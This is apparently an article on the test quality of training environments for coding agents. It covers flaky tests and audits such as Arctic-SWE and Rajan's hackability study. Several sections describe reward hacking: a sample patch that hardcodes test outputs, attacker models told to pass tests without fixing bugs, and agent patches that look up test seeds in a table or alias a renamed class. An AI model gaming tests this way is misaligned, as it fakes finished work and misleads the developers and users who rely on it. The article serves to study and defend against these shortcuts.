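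The seven Django patches passed all 42 of their runs on the first machine but failed all 42 when the experiment was repeated on a second. The logs from the second machine showed the same database errors as the archive. On either machine alone, the task would have looked stable no matter how many times the tests were run. Unless all the machines in a training cluster behave alike, the reward on such a task depends on where the rollout runs.

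Using rebuilt containers with newer images on the second machine also changed the majority verdict for 16 patches (0.8%). Eight of these were for Astropy, an astronomy library. They failed every run with the old images and passed every run with the new ones, which contained a different version of pytest. Ding and colleagues did not test whether the pytest version was the cause.

These rates are low, and none of the changes altered which version of the agent scored best. But people had already screened SWE-bench Verified, and the selected patches came from only three projects. Automatically mined tasks are probably less stable. Li and colleagues discarded 9.4% of their SWE-rebench candidates after just three runs, but they also varied the seeds and test order, and they counted a change in any test, while Ding and colleagues compared only the final verdicts.

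### Dropping tests, fixing conditions and repeating the grading

Once the builder has found an unstable test, the possible remedies differ mainly in what they leave unchecked.

| Remedy | Main benefit | Cost in coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the test | Keeps the task | Nothing checks that behavior any more |
| Drop the task | Removes all of its unstable tests at once | The dataset loses some kinds of code |
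| Fix the seed, clock or network | Keeps the task and the test | The test covers only one set of conditions |
| Grade several times | Keeps every test | Little or none with averaging, but accepting any pass lets intermittent bugs through |

Dropping a flaky test loses little coverage if it is one of 51 pass-to-pass tests and other tests cover the same code. If it is the only fail-to-pass test, the task has to be dropped too. Tests of timing, threads and network connections are the most likely to be flaky, so coverage of those behaviors falls most. Without the scheduler's timeout test, an agent could break the timeout and still get full reward.

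Dropping tasks has the same bias on a larger scale. The 56 tasks that Prime Intellect removed from R2E-Gym are only 1.2% of the dataset, but they are mostly from two networking libraries. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) excludes three of SWE-smith's Python repositories entirely because of unstable network or file access, very long test suites or failed builds. One of them is paramiko, a library for SSH connections, so the agent gets no practice on that code. The pipeline runs each remaining repository's tests once on the unmodified code and allows at most one failure. One run reliably finds tests that always fail, but it has only a 5% chance of detecting a test that fails 5% of the time.

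Holding the test conditions constant should come first where it is easy. Fixing the hash seed, time zone and test order takes almost no effort, and it might have saved many of the 166 tasks that Li and colleagues dropped. However, a patch then has to work only under those conditions. For example, an agent might collect the units in a Python set and assume that hours come before minutes. If the fixed hash seed happens to produce that order, the patch always passes, although it would fail for many users. Using a different seed for each grading run could catch the mistake, but only if the tests themselves do not depend on the order.

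Fixing the random seed can also cause a correct patch to fail. The seed guarantees the same test input only if the patch uses random numbers in the same way as the gold patch. If the patch draws one extra number, all the later numbers in the test change.

Network replay has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues send package installations to a mirror with fixed versions. For the few tasks whose tests use the web, they record every request and response while the gold patch runs, then return the recorded responses during training. A new request must match a recorded one in method, address and content; otherwise, the system reports an error and they exclude the task. This keeps mismatches from being counted as failed patches, but it also removes tasks where a correct fix can reasonably send a different request.

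Ding and colleagues showed that a container with only the packages the gold patch needs can cause other working patches to fail. They built such containers for 11 Go tasks from SWE-Bench Pro whose gold patches changed a dependency. The gold patch passed on all 11 tasks. But of 15 agents' patches that had passed with their own dependencies available, six failed every run, and all six passed again once the missing packages were added. Because the tasks were chosen to expose the problem, the 40% failure rate does not measure how common it is. In a broader sample, none of 59 accepted Go patches was rejected when the network was switched off. A builder who blocks the network should therefore check the new setup with several correct patches, since testing only the gold patch would have missed all six failures.

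Grading a patch several times does not change the tests or their conditions. The average of $m$ independent gradings has the same expected value as one grading but only $1/m$ of its variance. This makes training less noisy but takes $m$ times as much grading. Averaging does not help with constant errors such as the Django task's, where every run on a given machine gives the same result. Li and colleagues averaged two alternative continuations per selected step instead of using one, and gained 0.4 points in a single small experiment. That is too little to show a benefit, and the second continuation also averages out some of the agent's own randomness.

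It takes less compute to repeat only the failed tests and count a test as passed if it passes either time. In the suite of 200 tests, a correct patch then gets 0 only if the same test fails twice, which happens in about 0.02% of cases. Running the whole suite a second time and requiring one run with no failures would still reject 3.3% of correct patches. Repeating only the failed tests requires a separate result for each test. The repeated tests should run in a fresh container, along with any earlier tests they depend on.

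Rerunning failed tests also makes wrong patches more likely to pass. If an agent's patch introduces a threading bug that makes one test fail half the time, a single run accepts the patch in 50% of cases, and allowing one rerun raises that to 75%. The builder can limit this by rerunning only tests that have also failed at random with the gold patch and counting any other failure the first time.

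## Looking for wrong patches that the tests accept

The checks so far run the tests only on the buggy code and the fixed code. Because they never try a wrong fix, they cannot find tests that would accept one, no matter how many times they are repeated.

### A patch for one input

In the five-test example, only three tests grade the agent, because the gold patch fails the other two. Suppose that `test_parse_list` checks a single case, that `parse_list("45m,1h30m")` returns `[2700, 5400]`. An agent could then submit this patch:

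```python
def parse_duration(text):
    if text == "1h 30m":
        return 5400
    return old_parse_duration(text)

def parse_list(text):
    return [2700, 5400]
```

Here `old_parse_duration` is the original function, bug included, under a new name.

| Test | Buggy code | Gold patch | This patch | Used for grading? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `test_space_between_units` | Fail | Pass | Pass | Yes |
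| `test_parse_list` | Error | Pass | Pass | Yes |
| `test_minutes_only` | Pass | Pass | Pass | Yes |
| `test_trailing_text` | Pass | Fail | Pass | No |
| `test_local_time` | Fail | Fail | Fail | No |

The patch gets full reward, although "2h 15m" still gives 7,200 instead of 8,100 and `parse_list` returns the same two numbers for any text. Only `test_trailing_text` distinguishes this patch from the gold patch, and that test does not count toward the reward.

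*SWE-ABS* (2026) describes two weaknesses in developers' tests. A coverage gap is code that the patch affects but no test runs. A semantic blind spot is behavior that the tests exercise but do not check closely enough, as with `test_parse_list` here. A tool can find coverage gaps by recording which lines the tests execute. To find blind spots, the SWE-ABS pipeline generates plausible wrong patches and looks for ones that pass the tests.

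An audit therefore needs a supply of wrong patches and some way to establish that they are wrong.

### An audit of three training sets

In Arctic-SWE, published in October 2026, Liu and colleagues had a language model write the wrong patches. They started with 21,099 Python tasks from R2E-Gym, SWE-rebench V2 and Scale-SWE, a collection in which a language model wrote each issue from the task's tests.

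They began by repeating the two-run check, without any model. They also recorded the result of every assertion in the fail-to-pass tests. An assertion is binding if it fails on the buggy code and passes with the gold patch. Suppose the test for spaces had two assertions:

```python
def test_space_between_units():
    result = parse_duration("1h 30m")
    assert result > 0
    assert result == 5400
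```

The buggy code returns 3,600, so the first assertion passes with or without the fix. Only the second is binding, meaning that it fails without the fix. A list of binding assertions shows what a patch must change to earn reward, and therefore where a wrong patch might take a shortcut and still pass.

This stage removed 3,238 tasks, or 15%, even though all three collections had already been through a two-run check. In 1,652, the gold patch did not make the declared fail-to-pass tests pass. Another 391 had no usable fail-to-pass tests, 126 had gold patches that did not apply, and 176 used test runners that the assertion recorder could not get data from. The remaining 893 had no container image or could not be measured reliably.

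A model called Qwen3.8-27B then examined the 17,861 tasks that were left. It had the gold patch, the tests, the list of binding assertions and a shell, and it answered three questions in a fixed order, stopping at the first failure:

1. Does the gold patch fix the issue?
2. Do the tests grade what the issue asks for?
3. Does the issue state what the tests demand?

The model had to settle the second question by experiment. It wrote patches that a competent agent might produce from the issue alone, such as one that fixed only the reported case, and graded them with the same program that computes reward in training. If a patch it considered wrong got full reward, the tests counted as loose. It also wrote correct patches that differed from the gold patch, to find tests that were too strict.

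| | R2E-Gym | SWE-rebench V2 | Scale-SWE | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 3,606 | 6,584 | 10,909 | 21,099 |
| No container image | 0 | 0 | 310 | 310 |
| No reliable measurement | 69 | 317 | 197 | 583 |
| Failed validation | 22 | 959 | 1,364 | 2,345 |
| **Admitted by execution** | 3,515 | 5,308 | 9,038 | 17,861 |
| Inadequate gold patch | 96 | 499 | 331 | 926 |
| Loose tests | 986 | 1,155 | 3,210 | 5,351 |
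| Over-strict tests | 282 | 1,227 | 1,634 | 3,143 |
| Tests of something else | 28 | 642 | 215 | 885 |
| Judge error or faulty rewrite | 37 | 9 | 10 | 56 |
| **Kept** | 2,086 | 1,776 | 3,638 | 7,500 |
| Kept with a rewritten issue | 330 | 473 | 430 | 1,233 |

Loose tests are the largest category of rejections, at 30.0% of the tasks that had passed execution. Another 307 tasks had both loose tests and an inadequate gold patch, and the table lists them under the gold patch because that check came first. With those included, this method found loose tests in 5,658 tasks, or 31.7%.

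Scale-SWE has the highest rate of loose tests, at 36%, compared with 28% for R2E-Gym and 22% for SWE-rebench V2. Its issues are derived from its tests, so they rarely omit anything the tests require, and only 12% of its kept tasks needed a rewritten issue. But an issue can cover everything the tests check and still require behavior that they don't check. Who wrote the tests may also matter, but Arctic-SWE describes them as human-written in one place and agent-written in another.

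One task with loose tests came from Pillow. According to the issue, inverting a black-and-white image raised an error when it should have returned an image with every pixel flipped. The only fail-to-pass test called the function and ignored the result, so a patch that returned the image unchanged got full reward. Another task was to rename a class in a hardware-design library. The model added one line that made the new name an alias for the old class, and all 20 tests passed.

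Filters that only read a task seldom check whether its tests would accept a wrong patch. Liu and colleagues point out that the language models that rated SWE-rebench V2 had a list of seven warning signs about the tests, such as checks for names absent from the issue. All seven concern tests that are too strict, and none covers tests that a wrong patch would pass.

### How far the 30% can be trusted

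The audit measured the rewards directly but relied on the model to judge whether a patch was wrong. Liu and colleagues did not rerun the patches independently, and their examples rely on the model's account of what it ran. They call the rate a lower bound because the model may have missed some shortcuts, but that holds only if it was right about the ones it found. When the same model later returned to the 5,351 tasks to strengthen their tests, it judged that 281 of the tasks (5.3%) were not weak after all, and a different model might have disagreed more often.

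The model also had an advantage over an agent in training, because it had read the tests and the gold patch. The alias in the renaming task is easy to think of without them, but other shortcuts may be hard to find for an agent that cannot see what the tests leave out. An agent that makes thousands of attempts may still find some by accident.

### Comparing each patch with the gold patch

Rajan's *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* relies less on a model's judgment. Rajan runs the suspect patch and the gold patch on the same inputs, and calls a task hackable if its tests accept a patch that behaves differently from the gold one.

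The audit covers 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, all from Astropy or Django. Rajan shows an attacking model the issue, the gold patch's first 30 lines and the fail-to-pass tests, and tells it to make those tests pass without fixing the bug. The model proposes up to three patches per task, and Rajan runs those to which it assigns high enough confidence.

For each patch that passes, a program first checks whether the changed lines match those of the gold patch, ignoring whitespace, comments and one trivial difference in Python style. If they differ, Claude Opus 5.5 writes a probe, a script that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. The model also marks which inputs the issue covers. The probe runs twice with the gold patch, so that Rajan can discard inputs with unstable results, and once with the suspect patch.

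In a hypothetical example for `parse_duration`, Patch A is the special-casing patch above. Patch B correctly rewrites the function but raises an error for empty text, which the issue never mentions.

| Probe input | Does the issue cover it? | Gold patch | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `"2h 15m"` | Yes | 8100 | 7200 | 8100 |
| `"45m"` | No | 2700 | 2700 | 2700 |
| `""` | No | 0 | 0 | Error |

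Both patches differ from the gold patch, so either would make the task hackable. Only patch A differs on an input that the issue covers.

The text comparison turned out to matter. In June 2026, the first version of the audit reported that 14 of the 49 tasks (28.6%) were hackable. Three of them had passed only with copies of the gold fix. The November version corrects the figure to 11 tasks, or 22.4%, and adds a stronger attacker:

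| Attacker | Tasks with a passing patch | Hackable tasks | Hackable on an input the issue covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 11 (22.4%) | 4 (8.2%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, average of three runs | 32 | 28.3 (57.8%) | 10.7 (21.8%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 without the gold patch, average of three runs | 24 | 15.7 (32.0%) | 5 (10.2%) |

The tests were the same in all three rows, so these rates depend on the attacker as well as on the tests. They also depend on the number of attempts. In each run with the gold patch, Sonnet 5.5 found wrong patches that passed the tests for 28 or 29 of the 49 tasks, but across those runs it did so at least once for 35.

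Without the gold patch, the attacker often solved the issue even though it had been instructed to cheat. Of its 91 passing patches, 28 matched the gold patch, compared with 6 of 141 when it could see the gold patch. For a small bug, the shortest patch that passes may be the correct fix. The model may also have memorized the fixes, since the benchmark has been public for years.

The 32.0% figure comes from the setting closest to that of an agent in training, which never sees the gold patch. However, the attacker could read the fail-to-pass tests, which agents working on mined tasks usually cannot do.

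### Patches that had already earned reward

The attacker had instructions to cheat. Rajan also checked patches from agents with ordinary instructions, taken from three public collections of successful trajectories:

| Source of the trajectories | Patches compared by execution | Differ on a case the issue describes | Judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | 873 | 169 (19.4%) | 60 (6.9%) |
| R2E-Gym | 485 | 81 (16.7%) | 26 (5.4%) |
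| Open-SWE-Traces | 384 | Not reported | 9 (2.3%) |

The SWE-smith patches come from the 5,016 trajectories that Yang and colleagues used to fine-tune their model. Rajan compared one patch per task in 12 repositories with the gold patch, leaving out patches identical to it. Of the 873 patches compared, 530 behaved differently from the gold patch on some input, but in most of these cases the issue did not describe that input.

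Claude Opus 5.5 then reviewed the 169 patches that differed on a described case. It could clear a patch but could not flag a new one. It judged 91 differences harmless (for example, output in a different order or format) and could not decide on 18. In 15 of the harmless cases, the agent's patch followed the issue more closely than the gold patch did. The language model that writes SWE-smith's issues can describe the intended behavior incorrectly.

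In one wrong patch, the agent's code checked for the random seeds used by the tests and looked up the answers in a table. Writing it required knowledge of the tests, which SWE-smith leaves in the repository for the agent to read. Another patch removed security checks from a login service. A third, in R2E-Gym, sent a cookie to every subdomain of a website even when the user had chosen the setting that should prevent this. The last two could be ordinary mistakes that the tests missed.

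Open-SWE-Traces, from NVIDIA, contains rollouts on tasks from SWE-rebench V2. Rajan applied a stricter rule here, counting a patch as wrong only if two models flagged it and a further review confirmed it, so the lower rate does not show that these tasks have better tests. Eight more patches were each flagged by only one model and got no further review. If all eight were wrong, the rate would be 4.4%.

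No person labeled any of the patches in these three collections, so only other models checked the reviewer's verdicts. The reviewer marked 60 fixes in SWE-smith as wrong. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which did not see those verdicts, marked 56 of the same fixes as wrong, along with 32 others. The rate of wrong fixes is 6.4% if both models must agree and 10.5% if either is enough. All the reviewers and the model that wrote the probes belong to the same family, so they may miss the same errors.

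### When a different patch may also be correct

A patch can behave differently from the gold patch and still resolve the issue, as patch B does. If most differing patches were like this, we could learn little about the tests from the 57.8%.

The best evidence on this comes from people. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, developed PatchDiff, the method that Rajan's probes follow. They applied it to patches from three coding agents that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. On average, 29.6% of the patches behaved differently from the gold patch. The researchers inspected 77 of these by hand:

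| Verdict | Patches |
|---|---|
| Incorrect | 22 (28.6%) |
| Correct | 4 (5.2%) |
| Impossible to decide | 51 (66.2%) |

In the undecided cases, the two patches differed in behavior that the issue did not specify. For example, one issue was about an error when saving a figure in Matplotlib, a plotting library. An agent's patch made saving work but left the reloaded figure without its drawing area, while the gold patch kept it. The issue does not include any description of what should happen after reloading.

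A difference from the gold patch is weak evidence that a patch is wrong, so counting every difference overstates the number of wrong patches. Still, clearly incorrect patches in the sample outnumbered clearly correct ones by more than five to one. Wang and colleagues used this sample and the results of running all the developers' tests to estimate that about 11% of passing patches are incorrect.

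Running more of the existing tests would catch some wrong patches. SWE-bench grades a patch with only the test files that the pull request changed. When the researchers ran each project's full suite, 7.8% of the passing patches failed a test that the gold patch passed. But half of the 22 incorrect patches in the sample passed the full suite too.

An attacker's patches should be wrong more often than an ordinary agent's, because the attacker is told not to solve the issue. Rajan also read the 25 passing patches from Sonnet 4 and classified 11 as clear hacks, seven as borderline and seven as equivalent to the gold patch. If only the clear hacks count, 8 of the 49 tasks are hackable (16.3%) instead of 11. Nobody read the 179 differing patches from Sonnet 5.5, so the 57.8% has no similar correction. The 21.8% based on inputs that the issue covers is a safer figure for that attacker, although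 a model decided which inputs those were.

### Wrong patches from an untrained model

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, the audit of SWE-Gym, found a much higher rate of wrong patches. A 9-billion-parameter model attempted 512 audited tasks eight times each, before any reinforcement learning on them, and produced 1,854 distinct patches that passed the tests. The researchers counted a patch as wrong if two models from different companies both judged it incorrect and a script confirmed that it broke something that had worked before. To confirm this, the script had to give the same result on the buggy code and with the gold patch, but a different result with the agent's patch.

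By this rule, 484 patches (26.1%) were wrong. For another 37.3%, the evidence was not enough to decide whether the patch was wrong or correct. The wrong patches were spread across many tasks, with at least one in 224 of the 432 tasks that had a passing patch.

The number of patches marked incorrect depended heavily on the judge. Claude Opus 5.5 marked 705 as incorrect, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol marked 1,088. Both marked the same 656 as incorrect, and 172 of those had no confirming script.

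Two of the researchers also judged a small sample without seeing the models' verdicts. Of 15 patches counted as wrong, one agreed on 10 and the other on 12. If those proportions held for all 484, the rate would be between 17% and 21%. It could still be higher, because the rule leaves out incomplete fixes, such as a patch that repairs only one of the cases in the issue.

The 26.1% for SWE-Gym and the 6.9% for SWE-smith are compatible because the two audits count faults that rarely overlap. Rajan reviewed a patch only if it differed on a case that the issue describes. The SWE-Gym audit counts only damage to behavior that already worked, which an issue seldom describes. In SWE-smith, many patches with such damage would be among the 361 that differed only on other inputs, which Rajan did not review. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which wrote the SWE-smith patches, probably makes fewer mistakes than the 9-billion-parameter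 model that wrote the SWE-Gym patches. SWE-smith's tasks also tend to have more fail-to-pass tests.

### What a task permits and what agents submit

The audits measure different things:

| Audit | Who wrote the patches | What counts as wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, three training sets | A model looking for loose tests | The same model's judgment | 30.0% of tasks |
| Rajan, SWE-bench Verified | Sonnet 5.5, told to cheat and shown part of the gold patch | Any difference from the gold patch | 57.8% of tasks |
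| *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, SWE-Gym | A 9-billion-parameter model | Two models' judgment and a confirmed regression | 26.1% of distinct passing patches |
| Wang and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | Three coding agents | Human judgment, extrapolated | About 11% of passing patches |
| Rajan, SWE-smith | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | A model's judgment of differences on described cases | 6.9% of passing patches that differ from the gold patch |

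Strictly speaking, almost every set of tests is loose, because tests that compare outputs for particular inputs will accept a table of those inputs and outputs. Sonnet 5.5 wrote such a patch for SWE-bench Pro V2, a version of SWE-Bench Pro that engineers had spent 404 hours repairing. The patch's code for rewriting search queries was a table of the 16 queries in the tests. Rajan found that 23 of 100 tasks sampled from that benchmark were hackable, even under a rule that required each wrong patch to fail a new test that the gold patch passed.

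A builder therefore cannot remove every loose test. How easily an agent finds a wrong patch that passes matters more, and an attack gives only a rough idea of this. An attacker that can read the tests finds shortcuts that an agent without access to the tests would probably miss, but it also misses mistakes that agents make naturally. For example, single attempts by Sonnet 5.5 broke 9 of the 112 tasks in DeepSWE 1.1, a benchmark that shares its name with Together AI's agent. Rajan then checked 1,344 passing patches by leading models on the 103 tasks that had not been repaired or excluded, and confirmed 12 wrong patches on eight tasks, whose flaws the attacks had apparently missed.

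For R2E-Gym, we can roughly compare how often the tests are loose with how often agents submit wrong patches that pass. Liu and colleagues found loose tests in 28% of its tasks. In Rajan's sample, about 4.6% of the rewarded patches were wrong, counting copies of the gold patch in the total. If all the wrong patches came from tasks with loose tests, and the two samples were alike, about one in six rewarded patches on those tasks would be wrong. The rest would solve the issue even though the tests don't fully require it.

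The share of wrong patches among those submitted is more useful to a builder who filters trajectories for fine-tuning, but the share of loose tasks matters more in reinforcement learning, because the agent's patches change as it learns. Little evidence exists yet on how quickly wrong patches become more common during training. SWE-Gym trained its model for 80 updates and found that 29.0% of 300 randomly sampled passing patches from the training runs were wrong by its rule, close to the 26.1% from before training. A longer run, or a model better at finding shortcuts, could give a different result.

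## Looking for correct patches that the tests reject

Tests can also be too strict, and running the gold patch cannot expose that fault either. The developer usually writes the tests with the finished fix at hand, so the fix contains every name and message that the tests look for. The builder keeps only tests that pass with the gold patch. If the tests check a requirement that the issue omits, nothing fails until someone who has not seen the fix attempts the task.

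### Names, parameters, exact text and bundled work

Benchmarks mined from pull requests contain well-documented cases of tests rejecting correct patches. Three of the four cases below come from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The fourth, about spaces, is a SWE-Bench Pro task reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

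| Unstated requirement | What the agent reads | What the tests require |
|---|---|---|
| A name | pyreverse, a diagram tool that comes with pylint, should read Python's type hints | A function called `get_annotation` |
| A parameter | A request for a change to Django that doesn't call for any particular parameter | A new parameter called `edit_only` |
| Exact text | A description for Open Library, a book catalog, that calls for one space | Two spaces |
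| Bundled work | `nthroot_mod`, a function in the mathematics library SymPy, misses one root | That root, plus fixes for two other issues from the same pull request |

The pylint test file imports `get_annotation` at the top. Without a function of that name, Python cannot load the file and every test in it fails, so an agent can produce exactly the diagrams the user wanted and still score 0. In the SymPy task, OpenAI saw models correctly make the change the issue describes, then fail the tests for the other two issues.

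A model can also pass such tests by remembering the project. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on the Django task, it recalled that an `edit_only` parameter had been added around version 4.1. Reinforcement learning would strongly encourage a model to recall the original project's code. If one rollout in a group of ten remembers the name and the other nine write working code with a different name, the first gets an advantage of +3 and the others get −0.33 each.

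### Telling impossible tasks from hard ones

A correct patch that the tests reject looks much like a wrong one in a test log. To find out why agents fail, Badertdinov and colleagues took 300 tasks from SWE-rebench V2, 60 each in Python, JavaScript, Go, Rust and Scala. Seven models attempted every task three times, for a total of 6,300 rollouts. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded in 25.2% of its attempts and solved 32.7% of the tasks at least once. The weakest, gpt-oss-120b, succeeded in 8.8% of its attempts.

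The researchers identified three recurring problems from the trajectories. In suite coupling, a patch fixes the issue but breaks tests of other code. In implicit naming, the tests expect a name or another detail that the issue omits. In external dependency, the issue relies on a web page that the agent may be unable to open or that may have changed since.

They expanded these into seven labels and had gpt-oss-120b apply them to the whole dataset. The last column below is a rough assessment of whether an agent could discover the missing requirement, and has no equivalent in the dataset.

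| Label | Warning sign | Could the agent work it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Suite coupling | The tests cover unrelated modules | Often, by running the existing tests |
| Implicit naming | The tests use names that the issue omits | Rarely, unless the project follows a clear convention |
| External dependency | The issue links to essential information without quoting it | Only with web access |
| Ambiguous specification | The issue gives no clear expected behavior | Sometimes, from nearby code |
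| Patch artifacts | The tests need unrelated changes from the gold patch | Rarely |
| Implicit knowledge | The tests assume knowledge found in neither the issue nor the repository | Only if the model already has it |
| Inline tests | The gold patch itself contains tests | No, because those tests are missing when the rollout is graded |

The labeling model is given only the issue, the test patch and the gold patch. These are usually enough to spot an unstated name, but not to judge suite coupling reliably, because the regressions can occur in older tests anywhere in the project, and most of those tests are outside the test patch.

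Reviewers with access to the repository can make finer distinctions. OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, let reviewing agents search the project's files, run its tests and study failed attempts. The agent solving the task can often find details missing from the issue in nearby code, and having to look there does not by itself make the task broken.

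### When failing an unrelated test is fair

Suite coupling differs from the other problems because the failing test may be correct to reject the patch. In the earlier example, an agent's fix to `parse_duration` broke the scheduler, which the issue never mentions. The scheduler's tests are in the snapshot, so the agent can run them before it submits, and a reward of 0 trains it to check for regressions.

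The penalty is harder to defend if the old test checks an internal detail. Suppose a test replaces the library's private function `_tokenize` with a stub and counts how often `parse_duration` calls it. A correct rewrite that no longer needs `_tokenize` fails, although users would notice no difference. The agent could discover this by running the test, but it would then learn to keep the old structure even where a rewrite is better. A project's full suite may also take too long for the agent to run within its limits, leaving it no practical way to find the conflict.

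For coupled tasks, Badertdinov and colleagues suggest adjusting the reward, for example with partial credit. Using the raw share of passing tests as the reward would be risky, since Xu and colleagues saw a collapse when they trained on it.

### Filtering by the text of the issue

SWE-rebench V2 also filters out unclear issues before training. To choose the filter's prompt, Badertdinov and colleagues compared language models' ratings with human annotations of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three annotators had scored each issue from 0 (clear) to 3, and an issue counted as underspecified if any of them gave it a 2 or a 3. The published accuracies imply that about 38% of the issues, or roughly 646, counted as underspecified.

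Precision is the share of rejected issues that the annotators also considered underspecified. Recall is the share of all underspecified issues that the filter rejects. The counts below are estimates based on the published rates.

| Prompt | Precision | Recall | Underspecified issues rejected | Clear issues rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The annotators' instructions | 0.75 | 0.24 | 155 | 50 |
| The same, with added advice | 0.66 | 0.40 | 260 | 130 |
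| The same, with the gold patch and test patch | 0.83 | 0.10 | 65 | 13 |

Badertdinov and colleagues chose the last prompt because they wanted high precision. It removes very few good tasks, but it also keeps about 580 of the 646 underspecified issues, so filtering only lowers their share of all issues from 38% to 36%.

Hindsight probably explains why a model flags fewer issues as unclear when it has more information. With the gold patch in view, a vague issue is easy to read as a description of that patch, and the model misses what someone without the patch would have to guess.

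The finished pipeline removes a task if any of its three judges objects. With the annotators' instructions, the judges individually caught 24%, 18% and 10% of unclear issues, so together they would catch between 24% and 52%, depending on how much their objections overlap. They would also reject every clear issue that any one of them misjudged, so precision would probably fall. The combined recall is probably lower with the pipeline's own prompt, which produces fewer objections.

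In the published test of a three-judge "consensus", precision rose to 0.88 and recall fell to 0.06, compared with 0.76 and 0.22 for a single judge using the same prompt. Requiring all three judges to approve a task cannot reduce recall, so these figures almost certainly describe the opposite rule, in which all three must object before a task is removed. That rule would have rejected only about 3% of the SWE-bench issues. The actual filter removed 22% of the tasks that reached it, which fits unanimous approval much better. The comparison is inexact because SWE-rebench V2 draws on many less popular projects, whose issues may be less clear, and because the same stage also removes issues with sensitive information.

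Even a filter that matched the annotators perfectly would miss some over-strict tests. The pylint task is in SWE-bench Verified, so it had already passed a review by three engineers. Its issue explains well enough what the user wants, but its tests require one particular function name.

### Trying a different correct patch

A more direct check is to write a second correct solution and grade it. Liu and colleagues did this in their audit and found over-strict tests in 17.6% of the tasks.

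A fix for `parse_duration` that skips the spaces while reading the text would fail the generated test that calls `_strip_spaces`, because the fix never defines that helper. The failure would show that the test rejects a correct patch.

These verdicts need more caution than those about loose tests. One input with a wrong result can prove a patch wrong, but here the auditing model has to argue that its patch is correct even though the tests reject it, and no single input can prove that. A builder can strengthen the case by removing the disputed assertion and checking that the patch passes everything else. Failed rollouts provide further evidence, particularly if several different models fail because of the same missing name.

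A simple program could find many naming problems before any rollout by listing the functions and parameters that the test patch uses and flagging those that appear in neither the snapshot nor the issue. This should find `get_annotation` and `edit_only`, but not the second space in the Open Library task.

### Telling the agent what the tests require

For names and signatures, the simplest repair is an interface hint. Badertdinov and colleagues have a model read the gold patch and the test patch, then describe the new or changed functions and classes that the tests call. For the pull request that adds `parse_list`, the hint might be:

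```text
Function: parse_list(text)
Location: duration.py
Inputs: text, a string of durations separated by commas
Outputs: a list of whole numbers of seconds
Description: Reads several durations at once.
```

The agent still has to write the function, but it no longer chooses the function's name or location. Being given the location also means it doesn't have to find the file to edit, which is normally part of the work. The hints leave out constants and small configuration values, so tests that require a particular constant or an exact message are still unfair. Badertdinov and colleagues did not test how the hints affect training.

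SWE-Bench Pro covers more kinds of requirement. For each task, people use the tests to write a list of required behaviors and, where needed, add a description of the interface. If a test checks for an exact log message, the list includes that message. One Open Library task adds Google Books as a source of book data. Its requirements specify when to use Google Books and what to do if a search returns more than one result.

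When Deng and colleagues removed these additions and left only the problem statement, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. They attribute the drop to tests that reject valid solutions. That is probably the main cause, but the requirements and interfaces also name files and functions, which makes the work easier. The drop therefore probably overstates how many valid solutions the tests would reject.

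With a full list of requirements, the agent mainly practices implementing a specification. It gets less practice with the vague reports real users write, where part of the job is deciding what they need. People can also make mistakes in the added text. In the Open Library task about spaces, an agent that followed the description exactly would fail.

Liu and colleagues make a smaller change, rewriting the issue only where it omits something the tests legitimately require, as it did in 1,233 tasks. The auditing model adds the missing behavior to the issue and keeps the user's tone and example code. It must describe what should happen without explaining how, and may not name private helpers or file locations introduced by the gold patch.

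Suppose the tests for `parse_duration` expect an error for "1h 30x", but the issue never mentions invalid units. If the tests accept any error, the model can add the sentence "An unknown unit should raise an error" to the issue, because users would notice this behavior. But if a test imports `_strip_spaces`, Liu and colleagues reject the task. Adding that name to the issue would make the task solvable, but the agent would then practice copying the developer's design. Their model also judges the tests before it considers changing the issue, because otherwise it could write every over-strict requirement into the issue and make the tasks appear well specified.

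### Reviewing each fail-to-pass test

The builder can also change the tests rather than the issue. For SWE-Bench Pro, Deng and colleagues had people check every fail-to-pass test. The reviewers dropped a test if it was irrelevant to the task description or too broad, and the whole task if no suitable test remained.

This is the natural remedy for bundled work. In the SymPy task, removing the tests for the other two issues would leave a fair task about the missing root. The agent would see the same issue and get the reward for solving it.

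Each removed test also makes it easier for a wrong patch to pass. If a test checks both the requested behavior and a name the task doesn't state, dropping it leaves the requested behavior unchecked. Rewriting the test to check only the behavior avoids this but takes more work. Dropping individual tests also doesn't help when the whole file fails to load, as in the pylint task, where someone has to edit the import and any tests that use the missing function.

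OpenAI estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks are still broken after the review, and it has withdrawn its recommendation to use the benchmark.

### What the benchmark audits imply for training sets

OpenAI first audited SWE-bench Verified. Its model o3 attempted each problem 64 times, and the auditors selected 138 problems that it did not solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and a separate team checked any problem they reported. At least 59.4% of the selected problems had serious faults:

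| Fault | Problems | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that require particular implementation details | 49 | 35.5% |
| Tests that require functionality the issue does not mention | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other | 7 | 5.1% |

The auditors chose problems that o3 often failed, and over-strict tests make models fail, so the 59.4% does not apply to all 500 problems. If the other 362 problems were all sound, the rate for the whole benchmark would be 16.4%. The true rate could be higher, because a model that remembers the original fix can pass over-strict tests. Every model that OpenAI tested for memorization could reproduce details of some tasks or their gold patches.

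In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, an automatic filter picked out 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. Agents supervised by researchers judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the public set), while human engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). Reviewers examined only these 286 tasks, so the audit may have missed other broken ones.

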